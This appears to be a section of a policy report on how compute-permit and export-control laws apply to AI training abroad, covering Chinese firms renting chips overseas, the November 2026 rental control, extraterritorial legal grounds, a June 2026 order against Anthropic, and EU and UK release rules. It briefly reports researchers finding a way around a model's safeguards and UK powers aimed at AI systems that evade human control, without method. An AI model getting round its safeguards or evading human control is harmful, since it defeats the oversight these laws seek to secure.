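Chinese AI companies have used American chips in other countries' data centers for several years, because American export rules keep the best ones out of China. This is the best-documented case of AI computation moving abroad in response to a legal restriction. But the restriction applies to chips rather than training, and no government required these companies to get a permit for a training run. Until November 2026, American law also let them rent abroad the same chips that it stopped them from buying, which is probably why most of the known cases are rentals.

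### Who used what, and where

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips in Norway through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traces the deal through a company filing. The chips are at a site run by Nscale, the British company that is also building at Narvik. By the run-time formula used earlier, 2,000 B200s would need about two years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so this cluster alone was too small for a threshold-scale run. We don't know whether ByteDance trained models on it or only served them to users.

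The planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia is much bigger. Its roughly 36,000 B200s could do 10^26 FLOP in 41 days, so it is the only reported Chinese arrangement abroad clearly large enough for a run well above the usual American threshold.

The evidence of training is better for Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. The American government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). We know of no breakdown of how much of that training took place abroad. In July, Moonshot was reportedly also looking for more Blackwell chips for a significantly larger model, Kimi K4 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

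One of Moonshot's deals was in Indonesia. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* gives the price but not the number of chips. At SemiAnalysis' December price of $6.62 an hour, $150 million would rent enough B200 time for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at $2.50 an hour, enough for 1.7 × 10^26. The whole contract would therefore have paid for roughly one training run at the American threshold, if Moonshot had used it for nothing else.

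When Moonshot approached European data centers in the autumn, it mainly wanted capacity to serve its models, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It might well have used the capacity for something other than training. Renting abroad to serve users can still help with training, because it frees the company's chips in China for that work.

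Purchases are harder to trace than rentals. According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), one anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went through a gap in the rules between May 2025 and May 2026. If there were 200,000 chips, all B200s, they would equal 460,000 H100s, or about 6 percent of the AI computing power outside the United States. This estimate is tentative because it relies on a single source's account.

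| Company | Place | Reported scale | Owned or rented | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company (the hard drives case) | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Rented | Training |
| ByteDance | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Rented | Not known |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Probably rented | Not known |
| Moonshot | Foreign clouds | Not known | Rented | Training |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | $150 million deal, dropped | Rented | Not known |
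| Moonshot | Europe | Inquiries only | Rented | Mostly serving |
| Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Malaysia and elsewhere | Hundreds of thousands of chips, by one account | Owned | Not known |

The table includes only cases that filings, leaks and officials revealed, so it is surely incomplete. It does suggest that companies can arrange a single rental in months but need much longer to reach a large scale. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives had prepared for several months. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) says that Chinese internet companies have been building in Southeast Asia over the past two years, while the first American chip controls are four years old.

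### Owned chips and a year of legal doubt

On 17 November 2023, the United States began requiring chip export licenses based on where a company is headquartered, which closed off buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide license system. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule that May, and for a year exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied.

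On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two pages of guidance explaining that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. The guidance let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

Exporters had some reason to know this already. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a "presumption of denial" for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, meaning that BIS expects to refuse a license. That would make little sense if no license were required. Tolomia reports that Nvidia also told Reuters the Commerce Department had informed it of the requirement by letter. If so, it is hard to see how hundreds of thousands of chips were sold, unless the sellers were server makers or resellers without such a letter.

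A short notice could have settled the question, but clearing it up took a year. A government that enforced a compute permit through export rules could make the same kind of mistake, and a developer needs less than a year for a large training run.

### The November 2026 control on rented chips

The guidance did not restrict renting. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) noted that American law still didn't restrict cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. That changed two weeks later with a new control, 15 CFR 744.24, which requires a license for advanced chips going to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group D:5 country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says one aim of the rule is to hinder those companies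 from training advanced models.

The control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. For example, a server company shipping 1,000 B200s to an operator in Norway needs a license if it knows that ByteDance will rent them, but not if it checked properly and found no Chinese customer. If the operator signs up ByteDance a year later, the operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Otherwise companies could avoid the license requirement by waiting until the chips had arrived to name the customer.

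Export law often exempts a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule has no such exemption. A controlled chip therefore stays controlled inside a foreign-made server.

#### The threshold in chips and FLOP

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 333 B200s at 36,000 TPP each. That equals about 760 of the older H100s, or perhaps 220 of the newer B300s, which are faster at 4-bit computation.

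Running all year at 35 percent utilization, 333 B200s would do:

333 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 × 365 = 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 years, and one of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, would take more than 14 months. The control therefore affects runs far smaller than those an American compute permit would cover. That makes sense for a government that wants to slow a rival down, whereas a permit is supposed to leave small developers alone.

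An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between "linked" data centers, meaning ones on a network that lets them share work and copy data as a single system. Two sites with 200 B200s each for the same Chinese customer exceed the threshold only if they are linked. It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers, because BIS's explanation refers at one point to computing for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies".

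A Chinese company could still rent 300 chips from each of 20 unconnected operators. Chips at different operators would exchange results too slowly to train one large model efficiently, but they could serve users well enough. The control is therefore likely to hinder training more than serving, provided that the operators really are unconnected.

#### Exemptions and the grace period

The control doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows to each user. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on one. But the same chips can train a language model, so a data center operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. An operator enforcing a compute permit would need to know this too.

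BIS reviews all other applications case by case. This is less strict than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies seeking to buy chips, but nobody yet knows how many licenses BIS will grant.

The 90-day grace period for data centers that already served Chinese companies ends on 17 February 2027. If the Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200s was already running when the rule came out, it could do 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in those 90 days, enough for two runs at the American permit threshold. A grace period in a compute permit would therefore have to be much shorter than the 90 days businesses are normally given, or exclude new training runs.

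### How long the government took

The United States first controlled the rental of AI chips four years after its first controls on the chips themselves. This gap in the rules was well known, because BIS itself had decided in 2009 that cloud computing wasn't an export. Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that American officials were still considering limits at the end of August 2026. BIS filed the rule less than three months later, and it came into force three days after that. BIS would then take public comments until January.

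Much of the four-year delay was therefore probably a matter of political will. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't write the rule, which its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

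A government would presumably respond faster to developers avoiding a compute permit, since it now has a rule to copy. But a three-month response would still take up most of a 147-day training run, and the largest sites could finish the same run within weeks, so the government would need the rule ready before any developer moved its training abroad.

### Data center operators in the middle

The Chinese companies could rent abroad because other companies were eager to rent to them. Morales reports that ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and that the deal helped Nscale win business worth billions from Anthropic and Microsoft. An operator that depends so heavily on one customer has little reason to scrutinize what that customer is doing.

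An outsider would not easily have noticed ByteDance's involvement. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing didn't name ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. For this reason, the November rule takes the ultimate parent company into account and requires operators to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A permit law would need a similar test, or an American developer could avoid it by training through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

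Chip sellers were not much of a check either. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed, a cloud company, within four days of its founding in 2023, and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It also reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang.

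But an operator such as Nscale needs Nvidia's next chips and American clients, which makes it easier to pressure than Moonshot in Beijing.

### Early effects and objections

Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal the same week the government announced the rule. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, Yicai Global reports. The next day, Reuters reported that China's biggest internet companies were revising their spending plans to move money from Nvidia to domestic chips (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). The new plans may get them less computing, because Huawei is short of memory.

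Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, foreign computing has roughly doubled its pace. The estimate is uncertain because Moonshot could exaggerate the damage to win leniency or play it down to attract investors. Moonshot may also keep some access, since it can apply for licenses or rent below the threshold, and it may have other sources of computing. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported deal for 32 servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

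Host countries have lost business too. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk. Some people there won't regret losing these projects, because the boom has also strained local resources (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). But a government with that much investment at stake is unlikely to volunteer to enforce another country's rules.

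The details of the rule could still change. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's legal claims about earlier data centers contestable, and suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. If BIS raises the threshold or narrows the definition of "linked", it will become easier to stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites.

### Why American developers are in a different position

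Chinese companies went abroad because they couldn't get enough good chips at home. An American developer can get them at home, so it has a reason to leave only if it expects its permit to be refused or long delayed. ByteDance and Moonshot resemble applicants that the government has already refused, so their behavior is poor evidence of what a developer with a good chance of approval would do.

Chinese developers also faced little legal risk. We know of no Chinese rule against renting chips abroad, and the American rules allowed it, so a company could sign a contract with a well-known operator and plan for years of use. If a compute permit applied only inside the United States, an American developer would be just as free to rent chips abroad. It could probably move faster than the Chinese companies did, since it can buy chips for data centers in Norway or Malaysia without a license.

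The comparison would mostly fail if the permit requirement also covered training that a developer did abroad. American prosecutors can't easily reach Moonshot's managers in Beijing, but they can reach an American company's executives, bank accounts and customers. In these cases, Chinese executives didn't risk prison at home by using a cheaper cluster in Johor.

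## Laws that follow the developer across the border

When an American company trains a model in Norway, its executives, bank accounts and most of its customers stay in the United States, where the government can punish it for what it does abroad. International law generally accepts this, because states have long regulated their own citizens and companies in other countries. Applying a law to conduct abroad, known as extraterritorial reach, causes more conflict when the law covers foreigners.

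A permit law could cover a foreign training run based on the company that orders it, that company's control of a foreign subsidiary, the staff who do the work, the investors who pay for it, or the technology that crosses the border. American law already uses all these connections for other purposes. But no existing rule requires an American developer to get approval for a run in Norway, so Congress would have to pass one and word it carefully.

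### Why the law has to mention foreign training runs

American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. This holds even when everyone involved is American. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that the law against employment discrimination didn't protect an American citizen who worked for an American company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover Americans working abroad for American employers and the foreign companies they control.

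The modern test comes from two later cases. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, because the alleged fraud began at a mortgage company the bank owned in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them. It found no clear sign that the securities law applied abroad, and decided that the law covered purchases and sales in the United States, so alleged misconduct in Florida was not enough to bring share purchases in Australia under it.

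*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test for whether a federal law applies abroad. A court first asks whether Congress clearly applied the provision abroad. If not, the court identifies the conduct the provision focuses on and checks whether it took place in the United States. The European Community had sued the tobacco company under an American racketeering law, accusing it of helping to launder drug money. The Court held that the law covers some foreign racketeering, because it builds on other criminal laws that Congress had plainly applied abroad. But private parties could sue only over injuries inside the United States, because Congress had not clearly extended the clause on private lawsuits to foreign injuries.

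If Congress simply prohibited anyone from starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP without approval, a developer that trained in Norway would argue that the law focuses on the run, which took place there. The government could reply that managers in California ordered the run and engineers in California operated the cluster. The developer would probably have the better argument, and the lawsuit could easily last longer than the run.

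The FRONTIER Act may not apply to conduct abroad. It covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the Supreme Court held in *Morrison* that a general reference to foreign commerce doesn't overcome the presumption that US laws apply only within the United States. This may not matter much for the bill's reporting duties, because an American company would write and file its reports at home, but it would matter a great deal if the Secretary of Commerce ordered a halt to a training run in Johor, Malaysia.

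A few words of drafting can extend a permit law to developers who train abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) cites a statute that lets the agency regulate certain activities of "United States persons, wherever located". A permit law could use the same phrase for anyone who conducts, orders or controls a threshold-scale run. Since courts examine each provision separately, Congress should repeat the phrase in the sections on penalties and emergency halts.

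### The company, its subsidiaries and its investors

The most obvious basis for applying a permit requirement outside the country is where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters. This would cover an American developer that rents a foreign cluster, which is the most likely way of moving training abroad. The government could enforce the requirement at home with fines, court orders and criminal charges against executives. The requirement wouldn't cover foreign developers, and an American developer could try to avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary do the training, because a subsidiary is legally a separate company.

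The Treasury's outbound investment rule is a model for dealing with subsidiaries, and it already uses compute thresholds. Since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips, quantum computers or AI. It prohibits covered investments in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Between 10^23 operations and those limits, the investor generally only has to notify the Treasury. Models meant for military or intelligence use can trigger the rule at any size.

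An American parent company must take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the parent couldn't legally make itself. The Treasury considers whether the parent used its votes, trained the subsidiary's staff and audited its procedures. The duty falls on the parent, so the government doesn't need to prosecute anyone abroad. A permit law could hold a Californian parent responsible in the same way if its Norwegian subsidiary started a training run without approval.

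Control normally means more than half of the votes in the company or on its board, so two American developers that each held exactly half of a Norwegian joint venture would both escape the duty. Congress could lower the threshold to 25 percent for compute permits, but then some investors would be liable for training runs they had no power to stop.

The outbound rule covers one kind of training abroad. It applies to Americans who lease or develop property in China to set up a Chinese company that does restricted work. As written, it appears to prohibit an American developer from opening a Chinese subsidiary to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule has no similar provision for Norway or Malaysia.

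A law could also rely on investment alone, by prohibiting Americans from funding any developer, anywhere, that trains without a permit. That would put pressure on foreign start-ups that need American money, and the government could enforce it against investors at home. It wouldn't stop a developer with a rich foreign backer, such as a Gulf sovereign wealth fund. The Treasury can make an investor sell a forbidden stake, but nobody can undo a training run. A court could order the developer to delete the weights, but it would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

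The outbound rule is cheap to run. The Treasury expected about 318 potentially covered deals a year. It estimated direct costs to investors at no more than $9.2 million and its own first-year staff costs at less than $2 million. A permit authority would have far fewer cases, though each would need much more technical expertise.

Congress has since written the program into law through the COINS Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act will add countries and industries once the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027. The existing thresholds apply until then. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes that the Treasury must set up a process for finding deals that investors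 should have reported and didn't. A permit authority would need a similar process for finding unreported training runs, since the developers it most wants to review have the least reason to apply.

### American staff at foreign companies

A law can also apply to individual Americans who work for foreign employers. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (15 CFR 744.6) requires U.S. persons to get a license before supporting foreign nuclear weapons, certain countries' missile programs, chemical and biological weapons, or the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. "U.S. persons" include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Support includes any "contract, service, or employment" that they know may help with any of these. An American engineer could therefore commit a crime by working abroad for a foreign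 company, even without using American equipment.

The same regulation limits what Americans can do for advanced chip factories in China. But it exempts individuals who work for companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries, unless the employer is majority-owned by a Chinese company. A compute permit couldn't copy this exemption, because American developers would most likely move to friendly countries. Without the exemption, though, an American researcher in London could face prison for working for a British company on something legal in Britain, and Britain would surely object.

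This ground would cover a new foreign company that depended on American engineers. It would miss foreign researchers, who generally stop being "U.S. persons" when they leave the United States unless they are permanent residents. Enforcement against individuals abroad is slow, but most Americans would have a reason to comply because they would want to be able to come home. The outbound rule prohibits Americans from knowingly directing a foreign company's forbidden deal, but an executive who takes no part in the negotiations or the decision doesn't break it. If a permit law had the same exception, the American director of a foreign AI company could avoid violating it by staying out of the decision while colleagues approved a training run.

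In July 2024 BIS proposed extending these limits to Americans who help a broader range of foreign military and intelligence organizations, but as of August 2026 the regulation still didn't include the change.

### Nuclear assistance and technical knowledge

American nuclear law comes closest to a permit for work abroad. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits anyone from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium "outside of the United States" without authorization. The Energy Department's rules under the act, 10 CFR Part 810, cover technical help as well as technology transfers, and they extend to subsidiaries and contractors that an American company controls. The department has given general authorization for most civilian work with a list of trusted countries, so companies can proceed and report it. For other countries, a company normally needs specific approval.

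A compute permit could work the same way, with general authorization for training runs in some countries and individual approval in the rest. It would be harder to apply than the nuclear rules because a developer could finish a run in months, in a data center that looks like any other, while nuclear projects take years and involve large, recognizable plants that international inspectors can visit.

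The government could also regulate AI training abroad on the ground of technology transfer, by requiring a license to send training code, unfinished weights or technical knowledge to a foreign site, or to share them with foreign staff inside the country. This would cover an American developer that designed a model in California and trained it in Malaysia, but not one that did the design work abroad. It would also be hard to enforce because files are easy to send.

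In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that controls on sharing weights with foreign staff might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model, and would make it very hard for American companies to hire foreign talent. In June 2026 the government imposed such controls on one company without a new law.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a license. Mythos 5 had strong cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was the public version with more safeguards. The order applied to foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a license requirement on one company without public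 notice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the letter as the end of a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

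Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government then eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to search for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

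#### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the second provision an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

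The main dispute was whether anything had been exported. Under the "deemed export" rule, the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user receives the answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release.

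Harvard Law Review concludes that a model shouldn't count as released just because foreign companies could copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The department could argue otherwise, but the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

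Mayer Brown adds that the order broke with BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests BIS lacked that power, though Congress sometimes passes a law simply to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible. A model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something like a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

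No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It dropped the case after foreign users regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. (Spencer Fane represented Legion.)

Congress didn't settle it either. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about his authority and whether the department had skipped a required review by other agencies. One of them was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no such review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

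The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids the dispute because it requires a license for the chips in the data center, not for the customer's use of them.

#### What the order means for a run on foreign soil

The government made Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its best models worldwide in a single evening, on doubtful legal authority and without going to court. Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied. This is good evidence that an American developer would obey an order to stop a training run in Norway. In the earlier cost example, a developer refused a permit would give up only if its chance of being stopped abroad was above 92 percent. A chance that high no longer looks unrealistic for an American company that the government is watching.

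But the government has to know about the run. It could see that Fable 5 was on sale to the public, while a run in a rented building in Norway might leave no public trace for months. BIS has to address an "is informed" letter to a particular company, so it can't send one to a developer it hasn't identified.

The order also barely changed the legal position of foreign training, because it concerned finished models that Anthropic was already offering to users. Performing calculations in Norway is not an export, but BIS might require a license for the training code or unfinished weights that a developer sends there. Its case would be stronger than it was for prompts, because these files leave the country. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. But if the developer sent its code before the letter arrived, or if its Norwegian staff wrote the code, it might have nothing left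 to export. A permit law that covered American companies wherever they train would avoid these arguments.

### Leaving the United States

If a permit applies to American companies everywhere, a developer could try to escape it by reincorporating abroad, or its founders could quit and start a new company in another country. Some companies change countries readily, as Binance did, but Binance also kept its American customers, and serving them got it into legal trouble.

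#### Moving an existing company

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written before the June order, argues that the president could easily stop a major AI company from leaving. Shipping its chips abroad would be an export, so BIS could forbid it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could also freeze the company's assets and block its dealings with foreigners, without asking Congress. Banks that do business in the United States would have to stop serving it. The company would need to move hundreds or thousands of people, so it couldn't leave in secret. It would fall behind its rivals if it left without its technology, and its leaders could go to prison for taking the technology against orders.

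This argument is convincing for a large developer with most of its chips in the United States, but it depends on the president wanting to stop the move, and one who disliked the permit law might do nothing. The emergency powers act also has an exception for "informational materials", as the Harvard Law Review points out, and a company could argue that its model weights qualify.

A company would achieve little by changing only its legal address. A permit law could cover any company with its real headquarters in the United States. Congress could also copy a test from American tax law, which generally treats a new foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group doesn't have substantial business in the parent's country.

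Taxes can make a real departure very expensive. If a developer sold its technology to an independent foreign company for $100 billion, and nearly all of that were taxable gain, it would owe about $21 billion at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. That is more than four times the $5 billion cost of a lost run in the earlier example. Wealthy founders who give up their citizenship may also owe tax as if they had sold everything they own. But these taxes depend on past gains, so they barely affect a company that has none yet.

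#### Starting a new one

A new company is harder to stop than an existing developer. For example, a dozen researchers might leave an American developer after the government refuses it a permit, and set up a company in Norway. The table compares when each legal ground would cover them and when it would cover their old employer.

| Ground for requiring a permit | American developer training abroad | New company with American founders | New company with foreign founders |
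|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation or headquarters | Yes | No | No |
| Control by an American parent | Yes | Only if one American holds a majority | No |
| American staff | Yes | Yes | Only if it hires Americans |
| American investment | Yes | Only if it takes American money | Only if it takes American money |
| Technology from the United States | Yes, if it sends code or weights | Only if the founders take some with them | Only if the founders take some with them |

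The founders would still need money and chips. Few new companies could raise the billions needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP at late-2026 chip rental prices, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $230 million to $310 million. American investors can legally fund a Norwegian AI company today because the outbound investment rule targets China. If Congress barred those investments, a foreign fund could provide the money. The new company could get its chips in Norway without an American license.

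Redwood Research doubts that the knowledge in researchers' heads is enough to compete with the leading American companies. That is probably right for the first year or two. But a company doesn't have to lead the market to do a training run above a fixed threshold, and a run of that size will produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. The founders would mainly face delay and, if the law also covered sales, the loss of American customers.

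The threat of relocation is still mostly theoretical. After the June order, the libertarian Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* urged AI companies to move abroad, but no major American developer appears to have said publicly that it was considering a move. Anthropic's managers spent much of June in Washington negotiating with officials. The order lasted only 18 days, though, and a company planning to leave would have good reason to keep quiet. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have threatened to relocate before, to prevent regulation. Lawmakers can probably discount that threat from a company with a million chips in the United States, but a group of twelve researchers who own no chips could credibly make it.

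## Rules on release instead of training

The twelve researchers who set up a company in Norway could escape most laws aimed at American developers. A release rule would still cover them once they offered their model to American customers, because the rule doesn't depend on where they trained the model.

If the government reviews models at release, a developer faces the application costs, the delay and the risk of refusal wherever it trained the model. Moving training abroad then only adds costs, even for the weak applicant in the earlier example. But a refusal at release hurts less than a refusal to train, because the developer loses that country's customers but still has the weights and can sell the model elsewhere.

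### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest release rule in force. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. This includes free models supplied as part of a commercial activity, and models offered only as a download or through an online service. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation and deals with the authorities.

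On copyright, the Act directly addresses companies that train abroad to avoid stricter rules. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules. The preamble isn't binding by itself, and courts may not read the duty that broadly.

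The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that a failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. At December's rental prices for B200s, that much computation costs about $23 million to $31 million, a tenth of the cost of a run at the usual American threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

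The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they often know before a run is finished that it will reach the threshold. The Commission could hear about a large run in Malaysia while it is still under way, if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. The developer's other main duties are to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

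The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

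The EU kept these powers in a year when it weakened other parts of the Act. Jordamøn (2026), in *LLMs on Lockdown*, described the EU postponing several deadlines in May while keeping its framework for the most powerful models. We know of no fine or withdrawal under that framework so far, which isn't surprising after four months.

A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1.5 billion. That is much less than the $5 billion cost of losing a training run in the earlier example, so the threat of losing European customers probably matters more than the fine.

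### Britain's cyber bill

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie) urges the government to deliver them. While an earlier government bill was in preparation, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argued that it needed international scope because the developers are in many countries and their models cross borders easily.

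The government has instead added AI powers to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers the security of essential services. In September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the government would look at using the bill against AI systems that evade human control. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

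Descriptions of the amendment differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalize those that refuse.

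The bill could reach foreign AI developers through their British customers. It lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" of essential services, and Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the government's examples, such as companies that sell chemicals to waterworks. Smith argues that if an energy company or data center used an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier too, even if the customer had built its system on open weights. On that reading, a developer couldn't avoid the law by training abroad. It might avoid the law by refusing to serve British power companies and hospitals, but a developer that releases its weights can't control who downloads them.

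Both accounts could be right, because the clause may give ministers wide powers that they then use narrowly. Telecompaper also reports that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow.

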